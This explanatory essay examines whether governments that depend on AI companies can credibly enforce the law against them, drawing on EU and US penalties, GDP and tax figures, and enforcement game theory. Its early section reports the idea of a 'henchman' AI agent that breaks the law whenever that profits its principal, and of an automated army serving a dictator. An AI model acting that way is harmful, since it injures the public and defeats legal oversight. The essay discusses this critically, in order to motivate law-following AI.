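# Can governments enforce the law against AI firms they depend on?

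## What is an enforcement threat, and how can dependence weaken it?

An enforcement threat is a government's announced readiness to impose a penalty on anyone who breaks a rule. The announcement is usually enough to make companies comply. They file accounts and test products without being prosecuted, partly out of habit and respect for the law, and partly because they expect trouble if they stop. A threat is credible only if the government would still choose to carry it out after a company broke the rule. It may have legitimate reasons not to, because a penalty can interrupt a service that hospitals use, frighten investors or cut tax receipts. The penalty's disruption cost is what the government and the public lose in this way.

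Artificial intelligence raises the problem because so few companies build the most capable systems. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, Myers West writes that a handful of firms control the cloud computing, data and labour that large-scale AI requires. She is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and a former adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission. Governments have begun to depend on some of these firms for growth, revenue, defence and the running of public offices. A company that knows this may expect the state to punish it lightly or not at all.

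### Why obedient AI makes control of its owners matter

Much safety research aims to build AI that does what its owner or operator directs, but such AI could still harm the public. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two goals that people often confuse. A system has "direct alignment" if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the harm to others, and "social alignment" if it also takes account of everyone it affects. In the paper's example, a developer's recommendation model keeps people on a social network, as he intended, but political polarisation rises sharply. He sees this harm to the public but doesn't change the model, which is still doing what he wanted.

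Until recently, they argue, society governed AI indirectly, by imposing norms on operators, who controlled their systems. That is enough only if the operator respects society's norms and the system does what the operator wants. Obedient AI meets the second condition but does nothing to ensure the first. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "bad principal problem": if the person a system serves wants to misuse it, better alignment makes the misuse more effective.

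O'Keefe et al. (2025), legal scholars, describe a kind of AI agent they call a henchman, which is loyal to its principal and obeys the law only when that serves the principal. It avoids crimes that would bring the principal more trouble than profit, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, and commits the others. Its good behaviour therefore depends on the principal's fear of the law, and if the principal expects no penalty, the agent has no reason to avoid a profitable crime.

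Human employees used to be a further check, because they could refuse an order, talk to a journalist or testify in exchange for a lighter sentence. O'Keefe et al. point out that an AI henchman has no selfish reason to betray anyone and may have erasable memory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to states, where a dictator with a loyal automated army and civil service would no longer need the cooperation of human soldiers and officials.

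One answer, proposed by O'Keefe et al., is to build AI systems that obey the law even when their owners tell them to break it. For high-stakes uses such as government work, they would require proof that an agent obeys the law before anyone deploys it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of a trading system that will not engage in insider dealing. Such designs would reduce the need for punishment. But companies would have to build them, and would lose some customers if buyers prefer systems that break the law on request. The state would have to compel companies that refused.

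*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not establish that catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts catastrophe must also explain how influence turns harmful and why the mechanisms of correction fail. Law enforcement against powerful owners is one such mechanism, and the government's dependence on them is one reason it might fail.

### The range of penalties

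| Penalty | Who usually imposes it | What it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | A regulator or a court | The firm's finances; the service runs on |
| Corrective order | A regulator or a court | One practice or feature |
| Exclusion from contracts | The agencies that buy | Supply to the state itself |
| Suspension or recall of a product | A regulator or a court | Service to all customers in the territory |
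| Prosecution of executives | Prosecutors and criminal courts | The management |
| Break-up | A competition authority, often through a court | Ownership, and investment plans for a time |
| Seizure | The government, under a statute | The owners' control; the service too, if the handover goes badly |

A fine is one of the milder enforcement threats. *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots) up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for firms with a turnover above €500 million, so a firm with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. Grounds include breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, giving false or incomplete information, and refusing to let the Commission evaluate a model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce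 or increase the fine.

*Article 93*, in the same European Commission edition, provides for stronger measures. The Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its AI Office can first open a "structured dialogue", and if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition cases in which a company promises to change its conduct and the authority makes no finding of infringement.

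In the United States, federal agencies can suspend a contractor temporarily or debar it for longer. *Subpart 9.4* of the federal purchasing rules makes both measures discretionary and allows them only to protect the government, never to punish. Even when grounds for exclusion exist, officials can instead sign an agreement with the firm about its conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*. The Pentagon took a more unusual step against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It put the company on a list typically reserved for foreign security threats after Anthropic insisted on safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, the Irish Examiner's *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* reports, and Anthropic sued.

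Prosecutors in Paris are pursuing individuals as well as companies in a case about Elon Musk's social network X and its chatbot Grok. The allegations include complicity in distributing child abuse images, sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*. Police working with Europol raided X's Paris office in February 2026, according to Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (2026). In May the public prosecutor asked judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation.

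Breaking up or seizing AI firms remains mostly theoretical. Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) find market concentration at several layers of the AI industry and expect it to harm the economy and national security, but they think competition rules set in advance would work better than antitrust suits after the fact.

A penalty that is harsh for the firm need not be the most disruptive for the public. The servers can keep running if a chief executive goes to prison, but a three-month recall, which sounds more moderate, could stop work in every office that uses the model. Officials who fear the consequences can also hold back without breaking any rule, because under the European articles the Commission "may" fine and "may" request, and American officials may decline to exclude.

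If a regulator's threat to use its severest sanctions isn't credible, its milder measures also become less effective. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite describes enforcement as a pyramid in which regulators start with cheap, mild measures at the base and escalate when those fail. Firms cooperate at the base because they know the regulator can escalate. If everyone knows that the regulator won't order a recall, firms have much less reason to cooperate in a structured dialogue. Braithwaite concedes that poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations, and proposes that they do so through networks of allies.

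### Four kinds of dependence

In a hypothetical country with one large AI company, inspectors discover that the company hid a failed safety test. The law allows the regulator to suspend the company's main model for three months.

A halt in sales would first affect the treasury through lost tax revenue. Suppose the company and its staff pay 4% of all taxes. If those payments stopped along with the sales, the state would lose 1% of its annual tax revenue in three months, and would have to borrow that amount or cut spending elsewhere.

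A government can also depend on a company for growth and asset prices, even if the company pays hardly any tax, because it can still account for a large part of the country's investment. In this example, the company halts work on two data centres. Its shares fall within an hour of the announcement, and pension funds hold those shares, so people who have never used the model lose savings. The Fulcrum's *Is AI Too Big to Fail* describes the American stock market as seeming to depend on the earnings of a few companies.

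The suspension also affects services that the state itself uses. The benefits office uses the model to read claims and has let go the clerks who used to read them, so claims pile up on the first morning. The office could move to another supplier, but that would take a year. This is vendor lock-in, the inability to change supplier without high cost or long delay. The company is indispensable to the office because the office cannot replace the service at a tolerable cost in the time it has.

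Finally, the armed forces use the model to find flaws in their software, and a hostile neighbour is developing a similar model. The neighbour keeps working during the three months. The government counts this as a loss even if nothing at home breaks, because it fears becoming weaker relative to the neighbour. This is the hardest of the four losses to check, and so the easiest for the company to exaggerate.

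The harm from enforcement depends on the penalty. A large fine would lower the firm's share price without affecting the benefits office, while exclusion from government contracts would disrupt the benefits office and the army but not private customers. A government may therefore be able to threaten some penalties credibly but not others.

### What dependence is not

An official may go easy on a company for reasons other than dependence. Lobbying changes what officials believe or what the law requires. Capture means that an agency has come to serve the industry it oversees, often because staff move between the two. An agency without expertise may not see that a firm broke the rule. But even if the regulator in the invented country understands the safety test, owes the company no favours and wants the law obeyed, she has to decide whether to stop the benefits office on Monday morning, and waiting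 might be the better choice for that week.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of this in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Officials in a market economy need businesses to invest and hire but cannot order them to, so they have to offer inducements. Lindblom called the result the privileged position of business. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sees this privilege in the relationship between Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a factory. Earlier writers such as C. Wright Mills had traced business power to the overlap between economic and political elites. A review of Lindblom's book in The New York Review of Books objects that capital gets what it wants even where these elites do not overlap.

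Capture and dependence need different remedies. Braithwaite argues that regulation needs third parties to take part, because without them money will capture and corrupt it. Outside watchdogs may well expose a captured official, but they cannot take over from an AI firm that reads the state's benefit claims. For that, the state needs to find a second supplier or rehire its clerks.

In real cases, these causes mix. A lobbyist's best argument is often the disruption that enforcement would cause, and the official may have to rely on the company to estimate it. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* reports that the US government has come to see itself chiefly as an enabler of the AI industry, and that a "regulatory chill" has spread to the EU. Either dependence or successful lobbying would explain this. Once a substitute for the company is available, an official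 who was held back by the threat of disruption should start enforcing the law, so continued inaction would suggest capture.

People also confuse "too big to fail" with "too big to govern". A firm is too big to fail if everyone expects the state to rescue it because its collapse would do wide damage. It is too big to govern if everyone expects the state not to punish it effectively because punishment would do wide damage. A firm needs rescue when it runs out of money, but it can be too big to govern even when it is richer than ever. A small country that buys its AI abroad will probably never have to bail out the supplier, yet it may be afraid to punish that supplier. Conversely, a firm whose bankruptcy would ruin its lenders may be able to pay a large fine out of one quarter's profit. The two problems overlap only when a penalty is heavy enough to threaten the firm's survival.

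The forum essay *How Big Tech Becomes Ungovernable* makes the same distinction and blames switching costs. Leaving is expensive for governments and users, while the companies can expand cheaply, so the companies' power grows and becomes hard to reverse. The essay cites Google's 82% share of the search market, which shows little about what a government would lose by punishing Google. Its figure for SpaceX, 85% of American space launches, is stronger evidence because the government itself buys launches.

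### Two opposed starting views

On one view, a government that depends on AI firms cannot credibly threaten to enforce the law against them. The statutes remain in force, but ministers who need the firms' investment and services will always find a reason to settle, and the firms plan on it. Myers West gives this view some support when she writes that the firms have more economic power than many nations and have shown themselves willing to use it against policies they oppose.

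The opposite view is that a government's restraint is a choice, which a later government can reverse. Companies have no police or courts of their own. Their offices, staff and data centres are on some state's territory, and they rely on judges to enforce their property rights and contracts. A state that is angry enough can accept losing what a firm provides. Myers West also partly shares this view. She holds that nothing about AI's course is inevitable, and that effective national enforcement, combined with global coordination, could still change it.

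The Paris case supports both sides. Police got into X's office, and investigating judges can now issue warrants for people who ignore a summons. But Musk failed to appear for questioning on 20 April, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The US Justice Department refused to cooperate, calling the inquiry politically motivated, and Punto Informatico's *Elon Musk nei guai* predicts that it will also reject any extradition request. These obstacles reflect France's limited power abroad more than any dependence on X. France would presumably lose little if X suffered, so the case is weak evidence about a government that would have to shut down its own offices to punish a supplier.

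## How much do governments rely on AI firms today?

The United States has far more at stake in its AI companies than France has in X. It taxes them and their staff, its citizens own their shares through pension funds, and many of its agencies use their servers. But most published figures cover the whole industry, so they are at best a rough upper limit on what the country would lose by punishing one firm.

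### What AI adds to growth

Chen writes in *The Big AI State*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, that without investment in data centres and information-processing technology, the American economy would have grown at an annualised rate of just 0.1% in the first half of 2025. (An annualised rate is the growth that would result if the same pace lasted a full year.) The brief credits this widely repeated figure to a post on X of 27 September 2025 by the Harvard economist Jason Furman. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reports the calculation behind it: information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of GDP but 92% of its growth.

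Furman himself doubted that the economy would have stopped growing without the boom. He reasoned that with less demand from data centres, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors would have grown more. He thought this might, very roughly, have offset half of what AI added. Chen's sentence omits this qualification. Official statisticians have also revised the growth figures since then. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 and 4% in the second, about 2% on average, so the same subtraction might no longer leave 0.1%.

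It may seem odd that 4% of the economy could account for nearly all its growth. The reason is that a category's contribution depends on how fast it grows as well as on its size. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, use a formula whose main term is

$$C_t \approx \frac{N_{t-1}}{GDP_{t-1}} \times 4\left(\frac{R_t}{R_{t-1}}-1\right) \times 100$$

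Here N is spending on the category in current dollars, R is the same spending adjusted for inflation, and the 4 turns quarterly growth into an annual rate. The full formula adds a small correction for compounding. A category that makes up 4% of GDP and grows by 5% in a quarter therefore contributes 0.8 percentage points to annualized GDP growth, which is all of the growth if nothing else changes.

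Imports complicate this because GDP counts only what a country produces. When a company buys a billion dollars' worth of foreign servers, statisticians add a billion to investment and subtract a billion as imports. Furman's breakdown covered only investment. Leaving out imports matters because AI-related products made up 23% of all American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

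Soto and his co-authors try to correct for it. They add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then deduct net imports of computers and parts. Some of those imports are laptops for households, so the economists multiply the trade figures by capital goods' share of all capital and consumer goods.

Their estimate for the first quarter of 2026 depends heavily on the method. The economy grew at 2.1%, and Axios reports that AI contributed 0.73 points after deducting 0.45 points for imports. Without that deduction, the contribution was 1.18 points. If other activity would have replaced half of the net contribution, as Furman roughly guessed for 2025, only about 0.37 points remain.

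| What the calculation allows for | AI's contribution (points) | Growth without it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment only | 1.18 | 0.9% |
| Investment less imports | 0.73 | 1.4% |
| Investment less imports, with half replaced by other activity | 0.37 | 1.7% |

In the middle row, AI accounts for about 35% of growth. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* (2026) cites the same economists for the same quarter but gives 0.63 percentage points of 1.6% growth, or 39%, probably because it used an earlier GDP estimate. The revision therefore hardly changes AI's share.

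The net contribution also varies from quarter to quarter. In the last three months of 2025, AI investment added 0.75 points, but companies bought so much foreign hardware that imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. Estimates for longer periods vary too. An analysis co-written by Rubinton, an economist at the St. Louis Fed, attributed about 39% of growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related spending. She told ColoradoBiz that this was probably the maximum, since it included software, computers and research unrelated to AI. *US Economic Outlook* (2026), by the investment firm Morningstar, reports a contribution of 0.4% for 2025, presumably in percentage points.

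By the third quarter of 2026, growth had reached 4.3%, revised up from 3.4%. Brown attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by AI and software. In *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, the Russian business daily Kommersant cites analysts who calculate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off growth that quarter, and infers that AI investment is instead holding the economy back. But the same machines also count as investment once companies install them, which roughly cancels out the subtraction for imports.

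Better evidence supports Furman's point that AI displaces other activity. According to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1%. If AI firms built less, some of those workers and computers would presumably go elsewhere, though not immediately.

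These contributions measure changes in spending. If AI firms invested the same amount as last year, their contribution would drop to zero, even though builders would still have work. An actual cut would hurt more. If companies cut spending in a category worth 4% of GDP by a quarter, the country would lose 1% of GDP before accounting for imports. A penalty against one developer probably would not cause that on its own, because rivals could take over its customers and perhaps its unfinished data centres. The larger risk is that investors would see the penalty as a warning about every other AI firm.

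### Tax from profits, salaries and shares

A government can tax an AI company's profits, its employees' pay and its shareholders' gains. California depends heavily on taxing shareholders' gains. Riquelmy writes in *California advised to watch for stock market bust when budgeting* that the state's income tax receipts rise and fall with capital gains, and that it has benefited from a long market boom since 2023. Ireland, by contrast, relies on corporate tax from a few foreign companies.

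*The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), by California's nonpartisan budget watchdog, the Legislative Analyst's Office, begins its analysis with the risk from the stock market. The office expects $11 billion more revenue than it estimated earlier, Riquelmy reports, but about $13 billion in required spending leaves a $2 billion deficit. Even without a crash, the deficit would grow to about $15 billion by fiscal year 2028–29. If the market crashed during 2027, the deficit would be about $35 billion, according to CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026).

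The crash alone would therefore cost California about $20 billion a year. The watchdog's head, Gabe Petek, said closing the smaller gap of $15 billion would mean scrapping essentially every expansion of services since 2019–20, including health coverage for undocumented adults. The state also has less room to borrow than it once did. It already owes $30 billion from balancing earlier budgets, as Jefferson Public Radio's *California’s budget outlook has improved, but state remains vulnerable to market downturn* (2026) reports.

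These sums are for a general crash. California would lose far less if one AI company's shares fell and the rest of the market held steady. The sums still give the state's politicians a reason to dislike any enforcement action that might frighten investors across the sector.

Tax on company profits is different because heavy investment can reduce it for years. Since 2025, federal law has again let companies deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they start using it. Suppose a profitable company buys servers for $10 billion. If it had to spread the cost evenly over five years, it would deduct $2 billion in the first year. Deducting the whole $10 billion at once lowers its taxable profit that year by another $8 billion and, at the federal rate of 21%, its tax by $1.68 billion.

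The company pays this money back over the next four years, when it has no deductions left for those servers. But if it buys more servers every year, the new deductions keep postponing the tax. The treasury therefore risks less revenue today by punishing a fast-growing AI company than the company's size would suggest. A penalty that led the company to cancel its next order of servers could even raise its tax bill for that year, if its sales held up.

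A federal total for all three sources of tax would be hard to calculate. The official industry codes have no class for AI, and tax payments by Microsoft or Alphabet also cover profits from office software or advertising. Capital gains are even harder to attribute, because a saver who sells an index fund makes a gain on hundreds of companies at once.

### Share prices and household wealth

Scott (2026), in *With AI Stocks Representing Half The S&P 500*, puts AI-related companies at nearly 50% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. The total depends on which companies count as AI-related, since a chipmaker or an electricity supplier can be exposed to the AI boom without developing models. Still, these shares now move the whole market. They produced most of the year's gains and then led a steep fall in November, according to WLRN's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite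 goes negative* (2026).

On 20 November the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, closing more than 10% below its record of 6 October. Japanese and South Korean indices fell by more than 5% overnight. Anthropic had just made the largest stock market debut in history at $83 a share. Its shares dropped to $88.30 from a peak of $115.10 the day before.

Government policy was one of several causes of the fall in stocks. Investors worried about high valuations, and candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction had just won seats in the midterm elections. CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026) also lists tighter federal rules on chip exports. Nvidia had lost its chief executive to a scandal, and investors disliked the way AI companies were financing one another. Nobody can say how much of the fall came from politics, but it suggests that investors react to the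 prospect of restrictions long before any regulator imposes them.

Part of the loss soon disappeared. By 1 December the S&P 500 was up about 8% for the year, and Anthropic's shares, after briefly falling below $83, were back at $110.76, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Nvidia was still about 34% below its October record. A minister who had suspended an AI model on 19 November would have faced furious headlines the next day, without knowing that many of the losses would be gone two weeks later.

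A longer slump would do more damage, because people spend more when their wealth grows. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) cites research by Bigot and Espic that attributes about half of the 2% growth in consumption in 2025 to rising wealth. Household net worth rose 5% that year after inflation. The blog calculates that if net worth stayed flat in 2026, consumption would grow about one percentage point less and GDP about two thirds of a point less. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to keep it flat.

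Two thirds of a point is nearly as much as AI's net investment added in the first quarter of 2026. The two estimates measure different things, and household wealth includes much besides AI shares, but the comparison suggests the stock market may matter as much to growth as building data centres does. Higher-income households account for most of the increase in spending, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). The federal government has also bought shares in some companies in the AI supply chain, as Chen describes.

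### Models and clouds inside the state

American agencies buy their computing from a short list of companies. In 2020 the CIA chose Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud contract that serves the intelligence agencies. In 2022 the Pentagon chose the same companies, except IBM, for a contract worth up to $9 billion. For AI models, it signed agreements in mid-2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, though it has since moved to drop Anthropic's Claude. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, arranged for civilian agencies to use ChatGPT or Claude for one dollar per agency.

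Spending is a poor measure of dependence. An agency that pays a dollar for a model can come to rely on it as heavily as one that pays millions. The large sums in the Pentagon's contracts are upper limits on spending, so they are weak evidence of how much it uses the models.

*Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025) argues that government dependence on technology companies reinforces itself. Agencies hand complex tasks to companies with better technology and come to depend on them, and the companies use that dependence as political leverage to win more work. Governments have relied on powerful companies before. The paper discusses the big oil firms and the United Fruit Company, which built railways and ports across Central America. But the US government never relied on either to run its own offices. According to the paper, public bodies now store records, communicate and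 analyse information on private systems too complex for oversight agencies to audit properly. If that is right, dependence also makes violations harder to detect.

The paper gives good reasons to expect governments to depend on large technology companies as a group. But enforcement usually targets one company, and a government with four cloud suppliers could punish one of them if the other three could take over its work. If an office has built its software for one supplier's system, however, vendor lock-in may leave it with only one real option, even with four suppliers under contract.

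Models can also be easier to replace than clouds. An agency that uses a model only to summarise documents can probably switch to another developer's model within days, after some testing. Moving years of records and hundreds of programs to another cloud takes much longer. Google sells the Pentagon both cloud services and models, so a ban on the whole company would disrupt both.

### Which losses would come first

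Share prices would react first, perhaps to only a rumour of a penalty. Ann Hollingshead of the Legislative Analyst's Office said in a Jefferson Public Radio report that market downturns typically happen "within hours or days". People who need to sell soon would suffer at once, while others could wait for a recovery. Past crashes give some idea of how a fall would spread, but they had many causes, so they cannot show how far prices would drop after a penalty against one company.

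Public services would fail next, on the day a suspension took effect. An office that uses AI only to polish letters would hardly notice, unlike the benefits office in the earlier example. The information missing here matters most for enforcement. To judge whether it could suspend a supplier, a government would need a list of the tasks that depend on each model or cloud and how long replacing that model or cloud would take. Contract values don't include this information.

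Investment would take months to fall, because builders would finish many of the data centres already under construction. Economists would then struggle to measure the damage, since the national accounts have no separate line for AI. Soto and his co-authors have to infer AI spending from broad categories such as software and power facilities, which include plenty of other spending.

Tax revenue would probably fall last. California sets its budget about 18 months in advance, and in the Legislative Analyst's Office's scenario, a crash in 2027 leads to deficits of about $35 billion from 2028–29. The state would therefore have some time to save or raise other taxes.

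## When does a threat to punish stop being believable?

A government that has added up these losses must still decide whether to accept them, and it faces that decision only after a company has broken the rule. Announcing a tough penalty in advance requires almost no sacrifice and may prevent the harm. After the offence, the threat has failed to deter the company, and carrying it out would immediately stop work at the benefits office.

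### Plans that governments have reason to abandon

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, in which the policy that was best to announce in advance is no longer the best choice once others have acted. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the standard account, gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people were sure that the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that the government will protect the plain once it has enough houses, so they build them, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

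The government in this story never makes a foolish decision, because once the houses are built, the dams are worth their cost. Kydland and Prescott stress that the bad result does not come from short-sighted, stupid or evil policymakers. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds it surprising that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where no conflict of interest could explain it.

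Their two-period version shows exactly what goes wrong. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be what people do in each period, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ the government's policies, and $S$ the welfare of society. The functions $X_1$ and $X_2$ describe how people's behaviour responds to policy. An official who chooses $\pi_2$ when the second period arrives will satisfy

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0$$

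The policy that would have been best from the start satisfies a longer condition:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0$$

The added term is the later policy's effect on earlier behaviour, which arises because people expect the policy. By the second period, that behaviour has already happened, so the official ignores the effect. If $x_1$ is a company's decision to obey the law and $\pi_2$ is the penalty, this term is the penalty's deterrent effect.

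Rescues of failing companies have the same structure. *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2013) presents a model in which bankruptcy is costly but useful, because it gives managers an incentive to do well. In the model, a government that could commit in advance would leave private contracts alone, but a government that cannot has reason to intervene once firms face bankruptcy.

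### A small enforcement game

The following game applies this to a company that supplies the state. All its numbers are fictional. The company moves first and either obeys a rule or breaks it and gains G. The government sees the offence and decides whether to punish it. If it punishes, the company loses P and an immediate harm of B to the public stops, but the government and the public lose D from the disruption. If it doesn't, the company keeps G and the harm continues.

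Punishing is worth B minus D to the government, so it punishes only if B is at least as large as D. The company can predict this, so if D is larger than B, it breaks the rule, expecting no punishment. Otherwise it breaks the rule only if G is larger than P.

Suppose that B is 15, D is 40, G is 5 and P is 100. Punishing the company would prevent a harm of 15 but cause the government a loss of 40, leaving it 25 worse off. The government therefore does nothing, and the company gains 5. Parliament might raise P to 1,000, but this would not deter the company, because P does not affect the government's decision. If the harsher penalty is a longer suspension, D also rises, which makes the threat even less believable.

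B covers only the harm that punishment can still stop. If the company hid a failed safety test but has since fixed the model, B is close to zero, and even a slight disruption is enough reason for the government to drop the case. So in a single round, finished offences are harder to punish than continuing ones.

Suppose a second supplier could take over most of the work, which cuts D to 10. The government would punish, since 15 is more than 10. The company would gain 5 from breaking the law but lose 100 from the punishment, so it obeys. This works without anyone switching suppliers, so the government avoids the disruption, though it may have to pay to keep the second supplier available.

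A milder penalty can also make the threat believable again. Suppose a fine costs the company 8 and the state 1, and the company stops the harm when it has to pay. The government would impose this fine, which makes an offence worth 5 to the company unprofitable. But an offence worth 50 would still leave the company 42 ahead after the fine. Suspension would be severe enough to deter that offence, but the government wouldn't carry it out without a substitute.

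Legal limits on fines can create this gap. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion that breaks the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models risks at most the €600 million fine mentioned earlier. If it expects to earn €1 billion from the breach, the fine alone is no reason to comply.

| Penalty (fictional numbers, harm of 15) | Loss to the company | Disruption cost | Would the government impose it? | Deters an offence worth 5? | Deters an offence worth 50? |
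|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension, no substitute | 100 | 40 | No | No | No |
| Suspension, substitute ready | 100 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One fine | 8 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seven fines for one offence | 56 | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows that a government without a substitute still has options. The deciding factor is how much a penalty hurts the company for each unit of disruption. The company loses 8 for every 1 the state loses under the fine, but only 2.5 under the suspension. A government could therefore threaten a very large loss through fines alone, if the law let it. But if the fines were large enough, the company would have to cut its service or investment to pay them, which would be nearly as disruptive as a suspension.

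### How much reputation can add

Governments usually deal with the same companies for years, and other companies watch what happens. Suppose that one punishment convinces all of them to obey from then on, which averts a harm of H in every later period. If the government backs down, nobody believes it again, and that harm occurs each time. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the government gives to the next period compared with the present one. It then punishes if

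$$D \le B + H(d+d^2+d^3+\dots) = B + H\,\frac{d}{1-d}$$

With H at 5 and d at 0.9, the right-hand side is 15 plus 45, or 60. This exceeds the disruption cost of 40, so the threat is believable even without a second supplier. With d at 0.7, the right-hand side is about 27, which is too low to make the threat believable. The threat becomes believable once d rises above about 0.83.

A minister's d can be low because she may lose office, as well as because she is impatient. If she cares almost as much about next year as about this year, her d might be 0.95. But if she has only a three in four chance of still being in office next year, she weighs next year's benefits at 0.95 times 0.75, or about 0.71, and will probably not punish the offence. The country's future extends beyond her time in office, so a choice that suits her can be bad for the public.

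Even with a d of 0.9, the threat works only if companies conclude from a punishment that the government will punish again. If they regard it as a one-off and keep breaking the rule, the government has borne the disruption for nothing, and it may have foreseen that companies would react this way.

Growing dependence is a more serious problem. If D rises by 5 a year from 40, with d at 0.9 and everything else unchanged, it reaches 65 in the sixth year, more than the 60 that punishment could be worth under the most favourable beliefs. From then on, no company expects to be punished. Punishing in the fifth year therefore cannot secure future obedience, so the immediate harm alone would have to justify it. It doesn't, because D is 60 and B is 15. The same reasoning applies to the fourth year and each year before it, so the threat is not believable even today. Game theorists call a similar unravelling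 the chain-store paradox.

This conclusion holds only if every company is sure that dependence will keep growing past that point. The argument fails if a rival supplier might appear in the third year. Still, it suggests that a government can lose some authority now merely because companies expect it to need them more later.

### Why doubt about the government's resolve helps

So far we have assumed that the company knows exactly what the government would do, but in reality it has to guess. The minister may be stubborn, or voters may be so angry that she punishes the company regardless of the consequences.

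If the company thinks the government will punish with probability q, its expected loss is q times P. With G at 5 and P at 100, it obeys as long as it sees at least a 5% chance that the government is stubborn enough to punish. Raising P now does help, because a larger penalty deters the company even when punishment is less likely. For an offence worth 50, however, the company would obey only if it thought the chance of punishment was at least 50%.

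A government that would back down from a threat to punish its AI supplier has reason to hide that. It would be unwise to publish a study showing that it could not manage a week without the supplier, although its own agencies need that information to prepare for a break with the firm.

Companies' doubt about whether a government would punish them may last only until it lets an offence go unpunished. Suppose that one government in ten always punishes and the others punish only when they gain from it. If a company would gain 5 from an offence and lose 100 if punished, a 10% chance that an untested government always punishes is enough to deter it, since the expected loss is 10. After one unpunished offence, companies know that the government doesn't always punish, so they no longer fear punishment for the next.

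Real companies learn less than this from one decision not to punish, because they can't see the reason for it. The evidence may have been weak, or the damage from a suspension unusually large that month. The Hungarian economist János Kornai's work on rescues of failing firms supports a similar view. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), he writes that a firm's budget constraint becomes soft when another institution, typically the state, covers its spending beyond its earnings through subsidies, tax exemptions or cheap loans. The more likely a firm thinks such help is, the softer its constraint and the less it responds to prices. Kornai points out in *Soft budget constraint*, a later overview of the research, that a single bailout does not by itself produce this pattern of behaviour.

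Penalties can be soft in the same way. A government might fine a company 100, then award it new contracts the next year that bring 96 in extra profit. The company has lost only 4, less than the 5 it gained, even though the fine was reported as a record. To judge how tough a government is, one would have to look at both the penalty and everything the government does for the company afterward.

### How companies can raise the cost of punishing them

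A company may be able to influence D. *Monopoly and Soft Budget Constraint* (Segal, 1998) shows how a monopoly can exploit a well-meaning government. The government may subsidise an unprofitable monopoly because the public gains more from its product than the company earns. Knowing this, the company may deliberately invest too little so that it becomes unprofitable and qualifies for the subsidy. This can harm society many times more than a monopoly's high prices do. Capping the company's prices can make the problem worse.

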